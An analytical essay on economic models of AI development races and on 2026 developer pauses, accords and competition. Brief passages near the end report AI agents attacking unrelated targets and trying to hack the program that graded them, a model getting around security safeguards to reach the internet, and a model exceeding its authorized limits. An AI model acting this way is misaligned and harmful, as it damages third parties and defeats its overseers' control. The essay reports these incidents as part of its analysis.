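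Most of these models also assume that safety precautions slow developers down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives some support for this, noting that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. But some precautions may take little time, and others may make a product easier to sell. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build on an AI model bear some of the costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay its provider more for a safer one. Competition among those companies generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. Because this result concerns competition among customers, it is weaker evidence about rivalry among the developers themselves.

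The safety level a team chooses depends partly on how much safety slows it down. In the 2013 model, each point of safety lowers a team's score by one point. If better methods halved that reduction, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8 could choose a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.25. Halving enmity would have the same effect, but better methods don't require the rivals to trust each other.

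Nobody has measured enmity, µ or m for real AI developers. In the table of three states of knowledge, changing these inputs moves the chance of a disaster from 0% to 83%, so none of those figures is a forecast. Comparisons, such as the finding that lower enmity makes the race safer, are more useful, but some of them, including the effect of extra rivals, reverse when the assumptions change.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) begins to estimate the size of these effects. It separates the pressure to race into impatience for the benefits, harm that falls on others, and the contest for first place, and calculates each for a period of rapid AI progress. The accuracy of the results depends on how well the chosen settings describe that period, which researchers can't yet check against experience.

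## Models in which AI developers can slow down or stop together

If a disaster would ruin every AI developer, each may prefer to stop as long as its rival stops too.

Suppose two equally advanced AI firms, A and B, each earn a profit of 1 a year and discount future profits at 10% a year. Development raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 20% a year and lowers its rival's at 15% a year. It also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster given that none has happened yet, is 0.25 a year while either firm keeps developing and zero once both have stopped. The table shows each firm's expected profits, with A's first.

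| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 10, 10 | 2, 6.7 |
| **A races** | 6.7, 2 | 3.3, 3.3 |

If B stops, A does better by stopping too (10 against 6.7). If B races, A does better by racing (3.3 against 2), because B's work exposes A to the disaster anyway. In the prisoner's dilemma of the opening section, each rival gained by spending regardless of what the other did. Here, both firms stopping and both firms racing are equilibria, so their problem is to reach the better one.

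*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when AI firms manage to slow down or stop together. It opens with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, saying in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor also paused.

### How far two firms go before stopping

In the basic model, two firms start at the same level and advance at the same steady pace until they stop. Stopping is permanent, and each firm immediately sees when the other stops. The hazard depends only on how advanced the leading technology is.

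A firm whose rival has stopped compares two rates. A little more development raises all its future profits by some percentage, but risks losing them all. It should therefore stop when

growth in profit from its own technology ≤ hazard.

If the profit rates stay at 20% and 15%, but the hazard rises from zero with the technology and is 0.02t after t years of development, the hazard equals the 20% profit rate when 0.02t = 0.20, at t = 10.

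Competing firms go no further than t = 10. If both reach that point and one stops, the other sees this and has no reason to continue alone. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping, and both prefer that to continuing. Fudenberg and Koh also show that the leading firm goes at least as far as a firm whose rival had never left the starting point. Such a firm would also gain 20% a year from its own technology, so it too would stop at t = 10. Since the upper and lower limits are both 10, the two firms stop there together in every equilibrium.

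The example meets the proof's conditions. The hazard never falls as technology advances, and a rival's progress doesn't reduce the percentage a firm gains from its own progress. The gain minus the hazard shrinks steadily, and expected profits stay finite.

Over ten years the hazard adds up to 0.01 × 10² = 1, so the chance of a disaster is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. If the firms could commit to a common stopping point, they would take into account the harm they do to each other. When both advance, each firm's profit grows by only 20% − 15% = 5% a year, so they would stop when 0.05 = 0.02t, at t = 2.5 years. By then the hazard adds up to 0.0625, so the chance of a disaster is about 6%.

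| Both stop at | Yearly profit of each afterwards | Chance of a disaster | Expected profits of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 10.0 |
| 2.5 | 1.13 | 6% | 10.6 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 63% | 8.3 |

Competition leaves both firms worse off than if neither had developed anything. Yet neither firm would stop alone at 2.5, because its rival would go on to 10 and the chance of a disaster would still be 63%. If both survived, the firm that stopped would earn 0.37 a year and its rival 5.1.

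The figure of 2.5 assumes that both firms stop together. If they could share their profits, they would earn more by letting only one develop AI. That firm would continue to about 9.4, with a 58% chance of a disaster. In this example, a merger would therefore improve safety little, while a limit that stopped both firms at 2.5 would improve it a great deal.

A more dangerous technology can make a disaster less likely, because firms may stop developing it sooner. If the hazard rose twice as fast, at 0.04t, the firms would stop at t = 5, and the chance of a disaster would fall from 63% to 39%.

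This result depends on the assumption that stopping makes everyone safe. If the technology instead stays dangerous after development ends, stopping only keeps the hazard from growing. Fudenberg and Koh find that a firm then compares its profit growth with the hazard's growth divided by the sum of the hazard and the discount rate. At t = 10 in the example, that ratio is 0.02/(0.20 + 0.10), or about 0.07, well below the profit growth of 0.20, so the firms continue. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of technology now prolongs the race, because firms that already expect to lose everything have little left to protect.

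### When a firm can't see that its rival has stopped

If a stop takes time to detect, the firm that stops first loses ground and stays exposed to its rival's risks until the rival finds out. In the first table's case, where the hazard is 0.25 and both firms would like to stop together, racing forever is worth 3.3 to each firm. The next table shows what stopping first is worth if the rival races until it notices.

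| Average delay before the rival notices | Value of stopping first |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| 1 year | 7.3 |
| 2 years | 6.0 |
| 5 years | 4.3 |
| 10 years | 3.3 |
| 20 years | 2.7 |

If the detection delay averages more than 10 years, neither firm gains by stopping first, so racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium. With a shorter delay, every equilibrium ends in a stop. Each firm would still rather stop second, because it gains ground while its rival is stopped, so both may keep developing for a while. When detection is fast enough, this extra development shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

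Ten years is a very long time for an AI company not to notice that its main competitor has stopped. But the model assumes that news of a stop is never false, so it leaves out the harder problem of a firm that announces a stop and carries on in secret.

### Doubt about the rival

A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh add some firms that never stop and ask how much trust the other firms need, where trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop. The table continues the same example.

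| Average delay | Trust below which firms always race to disaster | Trust above which racing forever stops being an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 48% | 58% |
| 2 years | 33% | 33% |
| 1 year | 25% | 25% |
| Close to zero | 17% | 17% |

With a five-year delay and trust between 48% and 58%, neither firm will stop first. Both may stop on an agreed date, or they may race forever.

Above the higher threshold, two firms that are willing to stop might still fail to do so, but this becomes unlikely as trust grows. With 90% trust and a two-year delay, the chance that they fail is at most 0.3%. There is also a 19% chance that at least one of the two firms never stops, in which case trust cannot prevent the disaster.

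Faster detection encourages a firm to stop first, because its rival will follow sooner. But it can undermine an agreement to stop on a fixed date. Each firm is tempted to keep going until it has checked that the other stopped, and faster detection shortens that wait. At 50% trust, the firms in this example can stop on an agreed date if the average detection delay is five years. Between about 4.4 and 4 years they always race to disaster, and below 4 years they gain by stopping first. That harmful range is narrow, but it is wider in Fudenberg and Koh's own example, which has a much higher hazard and less trust. There it runs from about 2.3 years down to 0.56.

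### When safety research catches up

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same two economists let firms change speed, pause or restart at any moment. They also add a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm's capability does at full speed. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm is above the threshold, so if that firm pauses there, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up. Racing now means developing at full speed, and pacing means keeping level with the threshold.

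Suppose that safety advances at half of full development speed and the hazard is constant above the threshold. With the profit rates used so far, there are three cases:

- If the hazard is below 0.025 a year, firms that start level at the threshold can't keep pacing. By racing together, each would gain 5% a year in profit. Pacing gives up half of that, or 2.5% a year, which is more than the risk it removes.
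- If the hazard is between 0.025 and 0.10, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Pacing is better for both firms, but slowing down pays only if the rival slows down too.
- If the hazard is above 0.10, pacing is an equilibrium and racing in all circumstances is not. A leader at the threshold gives up half of its own 20% growth by slowing down, and the danger it avoids is worth more than that, even if its rival keeps racing.

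With a constant hazard, the general cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of full development speed, α is the gain from a firm's own technology, and β is the loss from its rival's. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs would fall to 0.01 and 0.04, so faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. When the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, pacing is also easier to sustain if firms are patient, because they care more about the greater dangers later in the race.

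The labels "only racing" and "only pacing" apply when firms base their choices solely on the current state of the race. If firms can also respond to past conduct, permanent pacing is still impossible below the lower cutoff, but the proof that they must race without pause holds only if they also discount the future heavily. With profit rates of 20% and 15%, the discount rate would have to exceed 120% a year.

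Firms that are already far above the threshold may not wait for safety to catch up. With a hazard of 0.05 and a discount rate of 10%, two evenly matched firms will pause if the wait is shorter than about 4.6 years. If it is longer, they keep racing, because they would lose too much growth and still face the danger throughout the pause. A pause therefore becomes harder to achieve the longer the firms have been racing.

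### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

AI companies usually have more capable systems internally than they have released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this by adding a fixed lag before a firm's progress becomes public and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace development can build a lead during this lag, and the lead remains after its rival finds out and starts to race.

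The table gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive when safety advances at half speed and the discount rate is 10%.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.025 | None |
| 0.03 | 11 months |
| 0.05 | 4.7 years |
| 0.08 | 14 years |
| 0.10 or more | Any lag |

In this example, a few months of secrecy matters only when the hazard is close to the lower cutoff. Firms that gained more from a lead, or lost more from a rival's, would be more sensitive to secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who follow a company's internal research could shorten the lag. A shorter lag would make pacing possible in more cases but wouldn't guarantee it, because racing together remains an equilibrium at every lag.

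### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan estimates how much longer three AI labs would take to get through a "takeoff period" if they coordinated. The period begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research that makes its AI more capable, puts another 5% into safety, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at one lab destroys what all of them stand to gain. Safety knowledge builds up over time and makes a catastrophe less likely.

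In one model, labs that choose for themselves put 50% of their computing power into capability research. The takeoff period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe. If a single limit binds every lab, the one that maximizes their combined payoff sets the research share at 0.06%. Takeoff then lasts 69 months, and the chance of a catastrophe falls to about 6%. If the limit can add no more than 12 months to takeoff, the best one still leaves a 47% chance of a catastrophe.

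The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose 50%. The model's result is how racing compares with the common rule given those judgements, not a forecast of these figures.

The common rule also relies on computing power doubling every six months, however little of it the labs use for research. By month 69 the labs would have about 2,900 times as much as at the start, so a tiny share is enough to finish. If a slower race also discouraged investment in chips, finishing with the same share would take much longer.

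### Dividing the blame

A lab should accept another month of delay if that month lowers the accumulated hazard enough. The table shows the minimum reduction needed, in percentage points.

| Reason for wanting to arrive earlier | Racing lab | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience for the benefits | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ignoring the risk to other labs | 0.50 | 0 |
| Better odds of winning the prize | 7.5 | 0 |
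| Reduction needed | about 8.3 | 0.25 |

The second row is the hazard externality. Each of the three labs counts only a third of the risk it adds, so it demands three times the reduction that impatience alone would justify. The third row is the contest, which disappears under a common rule because some lab wins the prize however fast the labs go.

The contest has the largest effect in the table, but its share of the risk depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction to 6% under the common rule. If labs first count all the risk they add but still compete for the prize, the chance falls to 33%. Removing the contest after that accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The average of the two orders is 65%. Neither order is more correct, because the contest and labs' failure to count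 all the risk strengthen each other: a lab that counts a third of the risk gives three times as much weight, relative to the risk, to anything it gains from speed, including better odds of winning.

The starting risk matters too. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, matching one forecasting group's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100.

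| | 75% risk when racing | 25% risk when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Research share under the common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Length of takeoff under the common rule | 69 months | about 48 months |
| Contest's share of the blame, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share of the blame, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

At 25%, the common rule reduces risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69, and the externality contributes more to the problem, on average, than the contest does. A policy aimed only at the prize, such as profit sharing, would then leave more of the problem unsolved.

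### Where the calibration fails

In this model, labs never choose a research share of 50%, however strong the contest is, if the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months or the chance of a catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. The same is true if a 12-month pause would leave a risk above about 49%, or if more than about 79% of the danger comes from having powerful AI rather than from advancing it.

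Some of these inputs are quite plausible. Gan cites median forecasts for the takeoff period of 9 to 18 months, part of which is too short for the model to fit. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, which are also outside the workable range. The model's risk figure should be higher than a general survey's because the model assumes a takeoff at full speed, but nobody knows how much higher.

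Labs still race even when the model fails to fit. If Gan keeps the strength of the contest fixed and shortens the takeoff to 9 or 12 months, labs put 95% into research, the most the model allows. When the risk is below 11.8%, impatience and the externality alone push them past 50%, and the division of blame no longer works.

### Why one lab's restraint achieves little

Suppose one of the three labs alone cuts its research to 0.06%. The other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of the improvement from a common rule. If that lab cuts only to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three labs did the same. Acting alone helps less because the other two labs are still racing, and a catastrophe at either of them ruins the careful lab too.

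Promises by all three labs would not hold either. Once the others have slowed down, each lab gains by speeding up again.

### Publishing everything

In Gan's model, open source could replace the common rule. If every lab publishes its findings about capabilities immediately, no lab can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each lab's research also advances the whole industry. A lab that does a third of the research brings forward a third of the benefits and adds a third of the risk. Labs therefore weigh the two as they would under the common rule and slow down to the same pace, an average research share of 0.06%.

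This result depends on developers publishing everything immediately. A developer that publishes six months late has a six-month lead, and research kept private brings back part of the contest. The model leaves out the help that published findings give foreign competitors. It also leaves out misuse by people who obtain the published work, because the only danger it includes is loss of control over AI.

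### Why audits alone do not slow the race

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, such audits can lead labs to do more for safety, but a lab still gains just as much by arriving early.

If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. But the labs would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, using up the rest of their computing power. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk would be about 4%.

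Better safety methods have a similar effect. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would race faster because speed would be less dangerous, so the risk would fall only to 66%.

The model doesn't measure how well audits work. An auditor who could delay an unsafe system would limit speed as well as check safety, which would be closer to a common rule.

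### How long a pause between countries can last

Rivals who agree to a common rule still need time to respond if one of them breaks it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the takeoff model to two countries that pause together, with one six months behind the other. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so by month 24 the follower would need only 5.7 months.

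The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive once the follower could catch up in less than about 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries could not sustain a pause at all. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, much longer than any of these.

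The costs and payoffs are again assumptions, but the example shows why detection alone isn't enough. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, ends its analysis once a violation is detected and leaves open what response would deter one.

### Where the models disagree

The table compares the assumptions behind the two models by Fudenberg and Koh and Gan's model of three labs.

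| | *Racing to Ruin* | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | *Prizes, Shared Hazard* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| What they choose | When to stop for good | Speed at every moment | One fixed research share |
| Response to a rival's restraint | Yes, once they notice | Yes, once they notice | No, because all choose at the start |
| When disaster can strike | While a firm is advancing | While the leader is above the safety threshold | Throughout the takeoff period |
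| Effect of time | The hazard grows as technology advances | The safety threshold rises | Safety knowledge builds up |

The models differ most on what one developer's restraint can achieve. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops once the hazard is high enough can end the race, because its rival sees it stop and no longer wants to continue. In Gan's model, labs can't respond to a rival's restraint after they have chosen. The 27% figure therefore applies to a lab whose restraint doesn't influence its competitors during the race, and it may be too pessimistic if competitors watch each other closely.

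The models also differ on how much the number of developers matters. In the worked example for *Racing to Ruin*, a single firm develops AI almost as far as two competitors do. In Gan's main case, going from three labs to two lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 53%, mainly because competition is weaker, while going from three to four raises it to 81%. A merger would therefore help much more if firms race mainly to beat each other than if AI would be just as tempting to a firm with no rivals.

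The models also differ on whether a greater danger slows developers down. It does in both models by Fudenberg and Koh, except when the danger persists after firms stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. Every player suffers the catastrophe, so its harm cancels out when a player compares going first with letting a rival go first. A larger catastrophe therefore doesn't deter the race, and it can even widen the range of conditions in which players deploy an AI they expect to leave them worse off. This reasoning applies to a developer that believes its rival will go ahead regardless. If the developer expects its rival to stop in response to its own restraint, a greater danger gives it more reason to hold back.

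## Are AI developers in such a race in 2026?

What an AI developer gains or loses by holding back depends on what its rivals do next, and the companies building the most capable AI had several chances in 2026 to see how rivals would respond. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) are in the lead, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. The record up to early December supports some parts of the argument that these companies are in a race to the bottom and contradicts others.

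### What compute and money buy

A developer can use its computing power, or compute, to serve paying customers or to work on its next models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Competition may not explain all of that spending, since a company with no competitors would also invest heavily in models it expected to sell.

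Heavy spending doesn't show that effort decides who wins, since a large enough prize would draw the same spending. A better test is how far a developer would fall behind if it cut back. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that a lab has to quadruple its research compute to double its pace. In its model, a lab that cuts its research share from 50% to 25% gets through the takeoff period in 22.1 months instead of 18. These figures rest on assumptions, not measurements, but if they are roughly right, a lab could halve its research share and lose only about four months.

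Frequent releases don't seem to give a developer much of a lead. Google released four models in seven weeks in the autumn. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the fourth scored 61 on an index of model ability, one point more than Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, but still ranked third, behind a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

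Google did gain on price. On coding tasks, Neon scored 59, against 58 for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Neon cost an average of $6.86 a task, compared with $15.47 for Fable and $12.61 for Opus. This price competition resembles the bakers' because customers get similar work for less money. It threatens safety only if developers cut their costs by testing less.

### How close the leaders are

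Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes in the capability lead between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. A lab that fell four months behind would have missed two or three leads of that length.

The field was still close in November. Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* gives index scores of 61 for Neon, 59 for Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, though Anthropic and OpenAI each had a stronger model than the one listed. Gaps of two points may not mean much, since in one test Neon scored 33.4% at its default setting and 28.0% when set to think for longer.

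Close rivals have the most reason to compete hard, and nothing in these figures suggests that a developer that fell behind has become discouraged and eased off. But the 17 changes of leader in 28 months are also evidence against the worst case in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where evenly matched teams drop every precaution because the slightest lead is certain to win. So many changes suggest that a small lead does little to decide who wins, either because luck matters or because a developer that is behind can jump ahead.

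Public rankings cover only released models. If one developer were far ahead in private, the field would be less even than it looks, and its rivals might not know. OpenAI has decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that OpenAI regards perplexity as its closest approximation of a model's IQ and hopes it will help developers agree on a shared measure. More openness would make it easier to judge who is ahead, but in the models of races, it improves safety only when a small lead doesn't reliably win.

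### What the winner would get

On 19 November Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, which UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) calls the largest in history. That sum reflects how much investors hope to earn from AI, which may differ from what AI will actually earn. The lead in the market had been changing hands every few weeks, so investors evidently thought a developer could be worth a great deal without a secure lead. This suggests that falling behind for a while is far from ruinous commercially.

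The prize is much larger if a lead can become permanent, which might happen if AI speeds up AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. He calls this recursive self-improvement. If the leader's models speed up its research more than its rivals' models speed up theirs, a small lead could grow instead of passing to a rival.

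The value of a lead depends heavily on how long it lasts. In the earlier example, a permanent advantage of 20 units a year was worth 400. The same advantage is worth less than 3 if it lasts seven weeks and about 379 if it lasts 60 years, so it makes sense to race almost as hard for a lead of several decades as for a permanent one.

History doesn't settle which of these to expect. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's later blog, argued that electricity, cars and computers had all been races, and that America's lead in cars lasted from about 1900 until the 1960s or 1970s. The commenter expected AI to be closer to winner-take-all, because the best system would defeat the others. Others replied that America led in cars because its economy was stronger, and that Germany's army relied on horses in the Second World War because Germany had less industry and less oil. If they are right,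 leading in a technology was more a result of a country's power than a cause of it.

Developers' beliefs about the size of the prize affect their choices in 2026 as much as its true size does. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first, which implies that the prize for the winning country is very large. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than build it in a way that gives up human control. Taken literally, this means OpenAI assigns a negative value to winning unsafely. However, a company gives up little by saying this, and it may not recognize an unsafe win until it is too late.

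### Safety as a cost and as a selling point

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that slowing down for safety hurts them competitively. This is partly because safety work uses the same people and machines as capability research. By late November, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety-related teams. More than 100 others, including leaders of its capability work, were to follow, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

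How much compute goes to safety is harder to establish. The 5% in Gan's models is an assumption. Gan also cites OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the safety of superintelligence, over four years. Because that amount is fixed, a developer could keep such a promise while safety's share of its compute nearly disappeared. If a company's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, an amount equal to 20% of the total shrinks to 5% after one year and 0.3% after three.

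Even a promised share of compute for safety research would be hard to check, because outsiders may struggle to tell safety research from capability research. Some safety research also makes models more capable. Developers don't have to choose between safety and capability when they do that research, so the race puts less pressure on safety than it would if all compute spent on safety were lost to capability.

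Safety can also help a developer compete. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom but describes a "Race to the Top" that counteracts it. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to name that practice to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in it. He sees similar effects, less often, among customers and in the media.

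This mechanism is plausible and fits the earlier finding that competition protects what people can see. Google, for instance, advertises that Neon lied less in internal tests than any of its earlier models. But Amodei has an interest in people believing this account, and he gives no figures. Job candidates and customers also can't reward precautions they never hear about, such as careful monitoring of a model during training.

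The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi in earlier sections) raises two further doubts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about its importance. His larger objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to raise other companies' safety standards, and this also leads those companies to race towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If the safety practices that spread are too weak for the systems that arrive sooner, the race to the top leaves everyone less safe.

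Much of the harm from an AI developer's weak precautions falls on others. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Amodei writes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI would bear only a small part of that damage, so it would take too little care if it considered only its own losses.

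Law could change this calculation. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their abilities. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes another of his proposals, a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days meant to prevent an AI from building its own successor without human involvement. Under such rules, skipping safety work would slow a developer down. Both were still proposals in December 2026.

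### Who slowed, and whether rivals followed

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Of the year's events, this one best fits a race to the bottom, because a developer known for caution gave up a safeguard in response to its rivals. It also fits the models in which a large lead makes a developer more careful, since Anthropic left open the possibility of pausing if it was well ahead.

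In July the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* urged the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow frontier AI. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed it, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The letter is weak evidence about the developers' incentives, because people who think AI is dangerous regardless of competition would make the same request as people caught in a race they dislike.

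Several developers then slowed down without an agreement. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the moment to a yellow flag in motor racing, when every driver slows down and nobody may overtake, but noted that AI had no such rule. These pauses are evidence against the idea that developers are in a race in which each rival always gives up more safety. However, the pauses were short and followed security incidents, so they don't show that either company would have slowed down without an incident.

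On 12 September, Amodei published the first of his two essays. It proposes that developers give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and companies then agree on limits to the pace of AI, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, even at some sacrifice. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all expressed support.

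We would expect this pattern if each developer were willing to slow down provided the others did too. But a developer that hoped its rivals would slow down while it carried on would say the same thing. Critics such as Cory Doctorow have warned that government intervention may mainly protect the leading companies. Amodei would apply his rules only to frontier developers, which partly answers that objection, but a smaller company would face the same limits once it caught up.

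Later that month, OpenAI went beyond an endorsement and paused training of its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing what standards its rivals followed. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

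Both decisions are evidence against a race to the bottom, but OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to hold the model back, because a model that exceeds its instructions is also a worse product. Waiting seems to have done little harm to OpenAI's competitive position, since by 18 November a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was one of the two ranked above Google's Neon.

All five developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on 29 September. A company that fails to carry out the promised controls and audits faces no penalty, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Because all six signed, none has to fear that accepting the audits will put it at a disadvantage to the others. This makes them less likely to cut auditing, but they are as free to race as before.

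Anthropic then provided the year's strongest evidence of restraint. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

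Six weeks is nearly as long as the typical stay in the lead, so the delay could make Anthropic miss a turn there. The pause was only partial, because smaller research projects continued. Amodei described these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and the record since February fits that description.

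It is too early to say whether rivals will match the delay. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Neon's release on 18 November, during the delay. That was 12 days before Amodei made the delay public, so Google can't have been responding to his announcement, and it had presumably trained Neon well before. OpenAI replied on 30 November by proposing shared standards and limits on how far AI should surpass people. This is less than a matching delay, but a week of silence from the other rivals would not prove that they intend to take advantage of the delay.

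So far, no developer that held back has disappeared. Anthropic raised its record sum after its summer pause, and OpenAI stayed near the top after two pauses. The February decision suggests that if restraint is being lost, it is because careful developers are lowering their standards rather than going out of business. But a few months is far too short a time to reveal the slow kind of selection described earlier.

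### Racing where there is no race

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, objects to treating this conduct as proof of a race. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she accepts that many people are trying to build AI very fast and say that they are racing, but she distinguishes this from being in a situation where going fast is the best selfish choice. Chess champions could similarly play aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They would be playing chess, but the event would not be a chess tournament in the sense that matters, and playing chess would be a bad strategy for anyone who wanted a prize.

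Grace cares about the distinction because people use the word "race" to justify moving fast despite great harm to others. They also use it to justify giving up on persuading rivals to slow down, since the rivals' incentives supposedly make them impossible to persuade. Both justifications require incentives that really reward speed, not just people who are hurrying.

In her second image, cities hurry to pull wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same. A horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers. Knowing that other cities are pulling in horses is not a good reason to want the biggest one in your own square.

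To see when she is right, suppose a single horse is equally likely to hold treasure or soldiers. If it holds treasure, the city that takes it gains 100 and the other city loses 50. If it holds soldiers, any city they sack loses 200. The table shows what the first city to decide can expect.

| | The rival would leave the horse too | The rival would take it, and soldiers sack only the taker | The rival would take it, and soldiers sack both cities |
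|---|---|---|---|
| **Take the horse** | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| **Leave it** | 0 | −25 | −125 |

In the first two cases, taking the horse is a mistake, and a city that rushes to take it is acting as if it were in a race when it isn't. In the third, taking the horse is the better choice, even though the city expects to lose by it. So Grace's objection is strongest when the builder of a dangerous AI bears most of the harm, or when its rivals would stop if it stopped. The objection is weakest when a disaster would strike everyone and someone is sure to go ahead.

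It isn't clear from the events of 2026 which case the developers are in, but the September statements fit the first better than the third. If the heads of the biggest labs would all rather go slower together, each lab may be racing mainly because it expects the others to. Evidence about what rivals are doing could correct that expectation if it is wrong, but it wouldn't help in a true prisoner's dilemma, where each lab does better by racing whatever the others do.

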